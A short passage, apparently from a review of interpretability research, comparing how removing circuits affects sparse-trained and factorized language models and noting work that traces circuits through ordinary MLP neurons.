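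Removing the sparse-trained model's circuit barely harmed or even improved its performance on two of four tasks, while removing the factorized model's circuits harmed performance on all four. The researchers chose the units for these circuits by attribution, which Gao and colleagues had found gives much larger circuits than their learned switches. The selection method may therefore partly explain the sparse-trained model's weaker results. Yan and colleagues also warn against assuming that each of their units has a single meaning.

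Finding sparse circuits may not always require training a new model or replacing its neurons with learned features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that the MLP neurons of ordinary language models are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, and they trace circuits directly through these neurons. Polysemantic neurons would still be hard to interpret.
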